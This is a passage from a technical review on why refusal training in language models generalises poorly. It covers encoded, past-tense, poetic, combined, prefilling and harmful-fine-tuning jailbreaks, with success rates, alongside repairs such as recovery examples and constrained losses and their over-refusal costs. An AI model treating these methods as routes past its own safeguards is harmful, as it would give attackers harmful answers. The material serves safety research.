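GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a clear response to 3 of the 32 prompts, and one of the three was harmful. GPT-4 gave a clear response to all 32, and 11 were harmful. About a third of each model's clear responses were harmful, although three responses are far too few to estimate the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. So the attack success rate could have risen from 3% to 34% just because the larger model had learned to read the encoding, not because it was worse at refusing.

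A gap can therefore open as abilities grow, because each code or language that a model learns in pretraining is another form in which it can receive a harmful request, and its refusals may not extend to that form. Wei and colleagues suggested that the next example might be ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 could not yet read reliably. But GPT-4 was not more vulnerable to every attack, since the role-play attack worked on 75% of prompts against it and 97% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two models also differed in their safety training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of ability.

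The encoded attack also doesn't isolate the effect of missing data. GPT-4 refused two-thirds of the encoded requests, so its safety training partly carried over to them. Encoding only the request produced harmful answers on just 9% of prompts, and the attack worked much better when the answer had to be encoded too. Wei and colleagues took this to suggest that the opening of an answer influences whether the model refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. They thought the safety data probably contained no encoded requests, but they could not check.

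Newer models are much better at reading ciphers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on science questions using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. The study measured how well the models could still answer, not whether they refused, so the results bear only on the ability half of the problem. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) had suggested that attacks using ciphers and rare languages, which tend to produce poor answers, may become a greater threat as models improve.

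### The past tense

A code is an exotic input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a gap in plain English. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about how people did the thing in the past. Each request got 20 rewrites, and the attack succeeded if any of them drew a harmful answer. As a control, they repeated the experiment in the future tense. The models date from 2023 and 2024:

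| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
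| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

The stricter judge was Llama 3 70B, instructed to count only answers that gave specific details. GPT-4 judged the other columns. Some of the rise comes from having 20 tries, but a single rewrite was enough for 57% of requests to GPT-4o. Asking about the past also changes the question slightly, and the o1 models' answers were often too general to help an attacker much. Even so, the stricter judge found harmful answers to at least a quarter of the requests on every model except Llama 3 8B, which had a system prompt that encouraged refusals. R2D2's developers had adversarially trained it against strings found by an automated search, but it still answered nearly every past-tense request.

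Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair the gap with examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each with the same one-line refusal, and tested it on the other 50. To keep it from refusing everything, they mixed in ordinary conversations, in four different amounts:

| Share of refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
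|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

At a 5% share, the attack succeeded on none of the 50 test requests, although an attack with a true success rate of nearly 6% would still fail on all 50 one time in 20. But over-refusal, the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused, rose from 3% to 22%.

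All four mixes contain the same 394 refusals, and only the number of ordinary conversations changes. The refusals' share of the mix therefore works much like a weight on them in the loss. Adding the new examples lowered the attack success rate from 74% to 24% and raised over-refusal by three points. Making the same examples count for more lowered the attack success rate from 24% to 0% and raised over-refusal by another 16 points.

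### Why the repair is strong evidence

Most jailbreak results show only that an attack works, but the repair also tests the cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added examples and trained the model to imitate them using the standard loss, with no new penalty or constraint. This closed the gap even for requests that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model had not simply memorised which questions to refuse. If the standard loss could not teach refusals that hold across tenses, a few hundred examples should not have been enough.

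There was no comparison run with 394 extra refusals in the present tense, which would have shown whether the tense mattered or whether any additional refusal training would have worked. The rise in over-refusal suggests that the model became more cautious in general. Later results make it less likely that general caution explains the whole effect. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 safety examples, half of them openly harmful requests and none of them jailbreaks. A judge model flagged 83% of its responses to one set of jailbreaks, the same as before fine-tuning. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the same data lowered the figure from 82% to 74%.

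Andriushchenko and Flammarion think models refuse past-tense requests less often mainly because those requests lie outside the distribution of the refusal examples. But they cite evidence that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, so absence from the data cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that a model represents an idea in much the same way across languages, but has to represent the tenses differently.

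Future-tense requests worked less well than past-tense ones on every model, which complicates the case further. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The o1 models, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its usage policies, give some support to the second explanation. Summaries of their reasoning included statements that a request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because it was about the past. In those cases the models misjudged a danger they had identified, which is a different problem from never having seen such input. *PAST2HARM* (2026) also reports the gap in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but its explanation assumes that present-tense instructions dominate the safety data.

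A request's style can also fall outside the training data. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues gave 25 models harmful requests in verse. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time and automatic conversions about 43%. The models had gone through different kinds of safety training, which makes it harder to attribute the result to any one loss function. A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), attributes the result mainly to mismatched generalisation, but allows that competing objectives probably act at the same time.

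### Patches and combinations

If missing examples are the whole problem, developers could stop jailbreaks by collecting examples of each kind of attack in turn. Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3 suggest that this approach has limits. The model resisted role play almost entirely, although one variant succeeded 9% of the time. Yet it gave harmful answers to 38% of encoded requests and 47% of requests buried among unrelated instructions, and at least one attack worked on every prompt. On a larger set of 317 prompts, the role-play attack they tried failed every time, but an attacker who could choose among three attacks succeeded on 99%.

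The data view predicts this pattern, since training on new examples should block attacks similar to those examples and perhaps no others. The results are evidence that collecting more data won't fully solve the problem, but weaker evidence against missing data as the cause. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) draws the same distinction between refusing particular wordings and avoiding the underlying harm, and recommends reporting how much more successful new attacks are than known ones.

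Training a model on examples of an attack sometimes fails to fix the weakness. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied harmful requests that break off mid-sentence. They sorted these into nine kinds and fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to refuse three of them, but the model got much better at refusing only one of the three. It got worse at refusing most of the other six. The same tuning raised the ASR on a small Qwen3 model. The past-tense gap may have been unusually easy to repair.

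Safety data may also cover each element of a combined attack but not the combination. In April 2026, Shida, Imai and Kansa tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. Their attack combined a particular layout for the request, an assigned role and a side task. The layout alone had an attack success rate of 14.3%, compared with 71.4% for all three elements together. They conclude that defences a model has learned against individual attacks do not hold when those attacks are combined.

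This is weak support. There were 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two rates are one category in seven and five in seven. Shida and colleagues did not test the role or the side task alone, so their results cannot show that the model resisted each one separately. The layout and the side task worked as well without the role as with it. Shida and colleagues also suggest that combinations overload the model's reasoning, which is not really an explanation about missing data.

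In 2023 tests on Claude v1.3, prefix injection and refusal suppression worked on only 5 of 32 prompts between them, and the Base64 attack worked on 12, so at most 17 prompts succeeded with any one of the three alone. An attack combining all three worked on 21. At least four prompts therefore failed with each technique alone but succeeded with the combination. Collecting examples of every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 known techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so at some point developers have to rely on the model to generalise.

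### Would another objective have needed the examples?

Adding past-tense examples closed the gap, but this does not prove that their absence caused it. With a better objective, the model might have learned from the present-tense refusals alone to refuse harmful requests in any tense. The original loss would then be as much at fault as the original data. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) suggests pursuing this kind of generalization by bringing a model's internal representations of equivalent requests closer together.

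There is some evidence that the loss affects how far examples carry. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used pairs made up of a plain harmful request $x$ and a jailbreak version $\tilde{x}$. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to answer $\tilde{x}$ with a fixed response that it earlier gave to $x$. In their alternative, the model writes its own response to $\tilde{x}$, and training minimises

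$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\sum_t\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that sees only the plain request. This is a KL divergence from a reference model with a safer prompt, much like the moved anchor of Su and colleagues.

After training with either method, models resisted nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks built on new requests. Han and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each model. On Qwen3 4B, the attacker succeeded on about 12% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning and on none after the alternative. On Qwen3 8B, the rates were 4% and 1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The two methods were about equal on gpt-oss-20b, though ordinary fine-tuning caused much more over-refusal. Because the methods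 used the same prompts but different responses, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the loss.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) also compared losses on paired prompts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained to match its outputs across each pair, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% when it was trained to match its internal activations. But the model trained on outputs answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the one trained on activations answered 88.3%.

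Both studies put jailbreaks in the training data. They show that the loss can change how much a model learns from such examples, but they don't show that a better loss would make the examples unnecessary. A direct test would train models only on refusals of present-tense requests, using several losses, and then test them on past-tense requests. Wang and colleagues came closer to this test, because their safety data contained no jailbreaks. When they first trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 72,000 trick questions, very few of them about safety, 73% of its responses were flagged after training on the same safety data, compared with 83% without the earlier stage. However, that stage introduced a new objective as well as new questions.

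Safe behaviour may also be harder to generalise whatever the data and the loss. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate controllers with and without a safety requirement. They imitated both about equally well on the training tasks, but imitated the safe controllers considerably worse on new tasks. The proposed reason is that the correct safe behaviour changes more sharply from one task to the next, so each example provides less information about similar tasks. Those were control problems, which are very different from chat. If the same holds for refusals, safety data would have to be denser than the data for a model's other abilities for refusals to generalise as well as those abilities do.

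## The case that learning word by word makes refusals shallow

Wei and colleagues explained prefix injection, where the attacker asks the model to begin its answer agreeably, as a conflict between training objectives. A third position is that the weakness comes from combining next-token learning with ordinary refusal examples. A model learns from those examples how to begin a refusal, but very little about how to stop a harmful answer it has already started.

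In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) use the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

### What a refusal opening does

Qi and colleagues tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of harm. Llama 2 7B Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. These openings make even a model with no safety training much less likely to give a harmful answer. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its response with "I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 16.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1%. The same longer opening reduced the pretrained Gemma 7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

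Pretraining explains this, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. The same pattern also gives safety training a shortcut. A model can pass ordinary safety tests if training makes a few refusal openings very likely, even if nothing else about the model changes.

To see whether released chat models had learned this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer $h$ to each request $x$. They gave the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer to both the chat model and its pretrained version, and compared the two models' predictions for token $k$:

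$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big)$$

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A few tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, so a high value could mean a change for the worse. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that in ordinary chat, the differences between a chat model and its pretrained version fade as the response gets longer, so the decline is not specific to safety. Prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer, give more direct evidence. Anyone running an open model can do this. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when prefilled with five tokens of a harmful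 answer, and 56.1% of the time with 20.

Qi and colleagues also use shallow alignment to explain two other kinds of attack. The first is an automated search for a string of characters to add to the request, usually chosen only to make an agreeable opening more likely. The second samples many responses under different settings until one doesn't start with a refusal.

### Why later tokens get so little training

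The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product over its $T$ tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x)=\pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\prod_{t=2}^{T}\pi_\theta(h_t\mid x,h_{<t})$$

Training can make this product tiny by lowering the first factor alone. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the answer's first token has probability zero and the rest, given that token, has probability one. The model never produces the answer on its own, but an attacker who supplies that token gets the whole answer.

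SFT does nothing to prevent this. It trains the model to imitate responses that people wrote, and people do not naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse, so the loss has no term for a context that contains a harmful opening. This is a coverage gap, but the missing input is the model's own half-finished answer rather than an unusual user prompt.

In RLHF, the model generates its own responses, so it could come across such contexts, but it almost never does once it has learned to open with a refusal. Suppose it starts a harmful answer once in a thousand samples, and stopping halfway would add 5 points of reward compared with finishing. Learning to stop would then raise the average reward by at most 0.005.

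The RLHF objective is not indifferent to these cases at its optimum, though. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the same holds for what follows any opening $y_{\le k}$:

$$\pi^*(y_{>k}\mid x,y_{\le k})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>k}\mid x,y_{\le k})\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

If the reward model scores a late refusal above a finished harmful answer, the optimal policy makes late refusals more likely than the reference model does. Training does not reach this policy because it relies on samples, and the relevant ones hardly ever occur. Qi and colleagues note a connection to exploration in reinforcement learning but do not pursue it.

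DPO differs again because its data do contain harmful answers, as the rejected halves of the pairs. But its loss depends only on the total log probability of each answer. If the probability of a harmful answer's first token falls from 0.7 to 0.001, the log probability of the whole answer drops by about 6.6. A drop of 6.6 spread over 300 tokens would give the same loss, so the loss does not favour the deeper change.

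### Two repairs for two threats

Qi and colleagues first tried to fix the problem with new data. They built 256 triples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $y$. From these they made what they call safety recovery examples, in which the response begins with $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and then switches abruptly to the refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these along with ordinary instructions:

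$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,y)\sim D_H,\;k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

$D_H$ is the set of triples, and $D_B$ pairs harmless instructions with the model's original responses so that the model keeps its usual behaviour. Both terms are the ordinary SFT loss, and the weight $\lambda$ was 0.2. Half the time $k$ was zero, which makes a plain refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

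The ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens. It fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI with optimised suffixes, and from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI with varied sampling settings. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests barely changed. None of these tests measures over-refusal.

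Qi and colleagues also varied the longest harmful opening in the training data. The columns give the number of tokens that the attacker prefilled:

| Longest opening in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

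Training on openings of up to five tokens gave good protection at five tokens but little at 40, while training on openings of up to 100 tokens still worked at 160. The protection therefore extends somewhat beyond the lengths seen in training but depends heavily on them, as one would expect if the problem were a gap in the training data's coverage.

The other repair changes a loss, and it addresses a different threat. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further on harmful data instead of writing a clever prompt. With 100 harmful examples, the ASR on Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in only six gradient steps, and the model's predictions changed most over the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that resists changes there:

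$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the customer's or attacker's dataset, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning. The gradient at each position is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\left(-\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

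This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than it was in the chat model. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 in first position, 0.02 in positions two to five and 0.89 after that, so learning nearly stops on most of the opening but continues almost as normal after the fifth token.

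After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 4.6% with this loss, compared with 88.9% with the standard one. A weak constraint on every token ($\beta_t=0.1$) left the ASR at 86.2%. A strong constraint on every token ($\beta_t=2$) lowered it to 0.5%, but a model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems with that setting solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 37.4% when the strong constraint covered only the opening. Part of the benefit came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, the ASR was 29.1%.

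It is tempting to set 2.8% for the data repair beside 4.6% for the loss repair, but the two figures come from different attacks. Qi and colleagues did also run the harmful fine-tuning attack on the model they had trained on recovery examples. With warm-up in every run, the ASRs were:

| Loss during the attack | Original chat model | After recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.4% | 51.5% |
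| Early tokens constrained | 4.6% | 5.2% |

The constrained loss worked far better against this attack than the data repair, and combining them brought no further gain. But the constrained loss applies to fine-tuning after safety training is over, so the table doesn't compare a safety objective with safety data. The loss keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, including any weakness to prefilling. It also helps only when the defender runs the fine-tuning, as with a company's fine-tuning service, because an attacker who has the weights can use any loss. So the paper doesn't show whether data or objective contributes more to jailbreaks, and only the data repair was an attempt to stop them.

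### The gradient argument

Lyu and colleagues try to explain why safety training stays near the start of an answer even though each refusal example supplies hundreds of tokens. Their explanation rests on a property they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to continue whatever the text has begun. They assume that after some position $t_c$, the pretrained model is almost certain of every next token in the training responses, whether these are refusals or harmful answers:

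$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

A language model computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The matrix $A=\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ describes how the probabilities respond to small changes in the scores. If one token has nearly all the probability, the softmax is almost flat, and nudging the scores changes little. Lyu and colleagues show that

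$$\|A\|_F^2\le 1-p_{y}^2<2\epsilon$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct next token and $\|A\|_F$ is the overall size of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Assuming that the scores' own gradients are no larger than some constant $C$, the chain rule then limits the gradient from each late token:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})\|<\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

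With $\epsilon=0.0001$ the right-hand side is about $0.014\,C$, so a late token has almost no influence on training.

The SFT gradient is a sum of such terms over the refusal. The DPO gradient is the difference between a sum over the refusal and a sum over the harmful answer, multiplied by a number between 0 and $\beta$. Late tokens therefore contribute little to either gradient. After one small gradient step, the late predictions have barely changed, so they are still nearly certain and a slightly weaker bound applies to the next step. Repeating this argument proves the theorem that training leaves the late predictions close to those of the pretrained model.

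The theorem applies only when training is short or gentle. It caps the learning rate so that the total movement over all steps stays below a limit, which depends on how much change in the late predictions still counts as small. Lyu and colleagues also assume that the early tokens become aligned, and prove only that the later ones barely change.

The assumption of near certainty is a bigger difficulty. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They argue that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well, and say the result supports a softer version of their assumption.

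At 0.5, though, the bound is useless, because the limit on $\|A\|_F^2$ becomes 1, which holds for any probabilities. The actual gradients are not small either. The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the scores has a length of at least $1-p_y$ and at most about 1.41. If the average probability is 0.5, the gradients for late tokens have an average length of at least 0.5, more than a third of the maximum for an early token. There are also far more late tokens than early ones. For example, one of Llama 2's refusals ran to 325 tokens. On these numbers, the early tokens need not dominate, though this does not refute the argument because gradients from different tokens can partly cancel.

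Measurements by Qi and colleagues fit the idea behind the theorem better than its exact form. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful answers, the loss and the gradients were largest on the first few tokens, which are the least predictable for a model trained to refuse. The same happened with harmless data. The chat model gave high probability to a cheerful opening phrase, but the new examples began directly with the answer, so the gradients were large at the start. On a dataset of conversation summaries, ten steps raised the ASR from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Surprising tokens produce most of the learning in these runs. However, the runs only show how later fine-tuning erodes refusals, so they do not establish how safety training builds them.

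The gradient argument may not be needed to explain shallow refusals in SFT. Larger gradients on the late tokens of a refusal would make the model better at continuing refusals, but they would not teach it to abandon a harmful answer, because the data contains no harmful answers. The argument is more relevant to DPO, where the data includes full harmful answers and training could lower the probability of every token in them.

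### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

If the tendency to continue is the underlying problem, an attack should not have to come at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue from there. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B, and even ten inserted tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Like prefilling, this requires control over the model's output, so someone typing into an ordinary chat window could not do it. But the result shows that a long run of refusal tokens gives little protection once harmful text follows.

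Their remedy is a form of adversarial training. For each request, the method tries inserting 50 tokens of the harmful answer at each of 32 random places in the refusal. It compares the model's likelihood of continuing the harmful answer from each place with its likelihood of starting one of four stock refusals. It then picks the place where the harmful continuation has the biggest advantage and trains the model to refuse from there.

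Lyu and colleagues compared this with two simpler kinds of training on the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat. All three used the 256 triples from Qi and colleagues, the same SFT loss on the refusals and the same weight on harmless data. The columns give the ASR for 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text:

| What precedes the refusal in training | Insertion, 25 | Insertion, 100 | Prefilling, 25 | Prefilling, 100 |
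|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Request and harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Request and worst of 32 insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The top two rows provide a control that the original study of recovery examples lacked. That study compared the repaired model with the untouched one, so any extra refusal training might have produced the improvement. Here both models received extra refusal training on the same requests, and only the harmful opening differed. Including it cut the ASR under 25-token prefilling from 75.3% to 3.8%.

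The scoring was crude because it counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase. Garbled text therefore counted as harmful, and an apology followed by compliance counted as safe. These errors could easily distort a gap of a few points, but they are less likely to explain a gap of 70.

Searching for the worst insertion lowered the ASR further under insertion attacks but made no clear difference under prefilling. On Gemma 2 9B, the ASR under prefilling was 13.8% for 25 tokens, compared with 7.1% for simple recovery examples. Lyu and colleagues did not train a model on random insertions, so the gain may come entirely from training on insertions rather than from searching for the worst one.

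They also tested the method on 200 HarmBench requests, using the benchmark's own scoring. The ASR fell from 34.5% to 2.5% under optimised suffixes and from 7.5% to 1.0% under PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt. They compared the trained model only with the original and did not report an over-refusal rate for these tests.

### Incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also trace shallow alignment to weak gradients at later positions. They argue that late tokens depend on longer context, which dilutes their training signal, and that early tokens receive gradients from many terms of the loss because they influence every later prediction. In this account position itself matters, whereas Lyu and colleagues argue that it matters only because later tokens are easier to predict.

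Bach and colleagues define a measure for this, the size of the gradient from the loss term at each position, but report no measurements of it. The measure would also miss half of their explanation, because it leaves out the gradient an early token receives from later loss terms. Qi's group observed gradient peaks where the data were surprising, which suggests that gradient size depends more on a token's predictability than on its position. However, neither study measured gradients during the original safety training.

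Bach and colleagues look for incomplete learning by finding base-favoured tokens, to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. They found more of them in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, about 45 compared with 30 in the first positions and 35 compared with 25 after position 15. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. It is hard to see why these tokens should indicate unfinished training. Probabilities add up to one, so any training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and those are base-favoured by definition. They were also most common at the start, where safety training had changed the model most. The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B as the pretrained model and the chat version of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

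An experiment that involved no training better supports the idea of incomplete learning. Bach and colleagues ran the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B together, and at each token adjusted the chat model's scores to amplify their existing differences from the pretrained model's. With four prefilled tokens, the ASR fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. There would have been nothing to amplify if safety training had left later predictions unchanged, so some of its effect apparently reaches past the opening, but too weakly to stop a harmful answer.

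They then built the same push into training. Their loss penalises the scores of the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts, and trains the model to match a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the chat model's minus 0.2 times the pretrained model's. On Llama 2 7B Chat, they compared this with Qi's recovery examples against the same attacks:

| | Prefilling | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|
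| Original chat model | 23.0% | 51.0% |
| Recovery examples | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Penalty and teacher | 0.5% | 0.4% |

This comes closer to a direct comparison of data and objective, and the two did about equally well. On a test set of 384 requests, 0.5% and 0.8% are two successes and three. Both methods also trained on harmful answers, so the comparison does not test the new loss on ordinary refusals alone.

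Bach and colleagues compared their method with recovery examples only on Llama 2 7B Chat, but they also tested it on newer models. The extra training cut the success rate of prefilling from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. Developers had evidently not removed the weakness from small open models in the years after Llama 2.

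### Whose fault is a shallow refusal?

The tendency to continue comes from pretraining, before a model has seen any safety data. It can help safety as well as harm it, since it also keeps a refusal going once one has started. It becomes a weakness when the safety data contains no answers that start badly and then stop. In the control run by Lyu and colleagues, changing only what came before the refusal removed most of the vulnerability while the loss stayed the same. This makes missing data the best-supported explanation for why prefilling works.

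This doesn't rule out the objective as a cause. DPO trains on complete harmful answers, but its loss gives no extra credit for making their later tokens less likely. RLHF would reward a model for recovering late in an answer if it ever sampled situations that call for it. A different loss or sampling method might therefore produce deeper refusals from data that developers already have. None of these studies tested that with ordinary refusals alone.

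The effects of safety training also don't have to be concentrated in a next-token model's opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. The trained and untrained versions then diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision and less afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so the reply still depends heavily on what comes before it. The form of the training responses determined where in the output the safety training had its effect.

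Shallow alignment also explains jailbreaks that get a harmful answer started, such as prefilling, agreeable openings and optimised suffixes, much better than those that disguise the request. When Qi and colleagues tested an attack that presents harmful requests as programming tasks, recovery examples cut the ASR from 82.5% to 53.5%. By contrast, the repaired model resisted prefilling over 95% of the time.

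## What changes when the data stay fixed and the objective varies

Researchers can test the effect of the objective alone by training copies of one model on the same examples with different losses, then attacking each copy. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this with six objectives in *Objective Matters*. They concluded that the choice of objective matters little for safety in short training runs but becomes "a primary driver" of robustness to attack in longer ones.

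Their study examines drift in chat models that already refuse harmful requests, not how models learn to refuse. They fine-tuned these models on ordinary tasks in school mathematics, engineering, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the experiment measures which loss function weakens them least.

| Objective | How it differs from SFT |
|---|---|
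| KL-regularised tuning | Adds a penalty for moving away from the original model |
| DPO | Widens the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | Adds a gap term, similar to DPO's, to the SFT loss |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Puts a control tag, such as one meaning "safe", before each prompt, in training and in use |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts |

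The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, with four others from the Gemma and Qwen families as checks. Training ran for between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. The five attacks asked for an agreeable opening, a persona with no rules, role play, an encyclopedia article, or a translation into Zulu before the answer. These are the ASRs for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent, averaged over attacks and training lengths, with 95% intervals:

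| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
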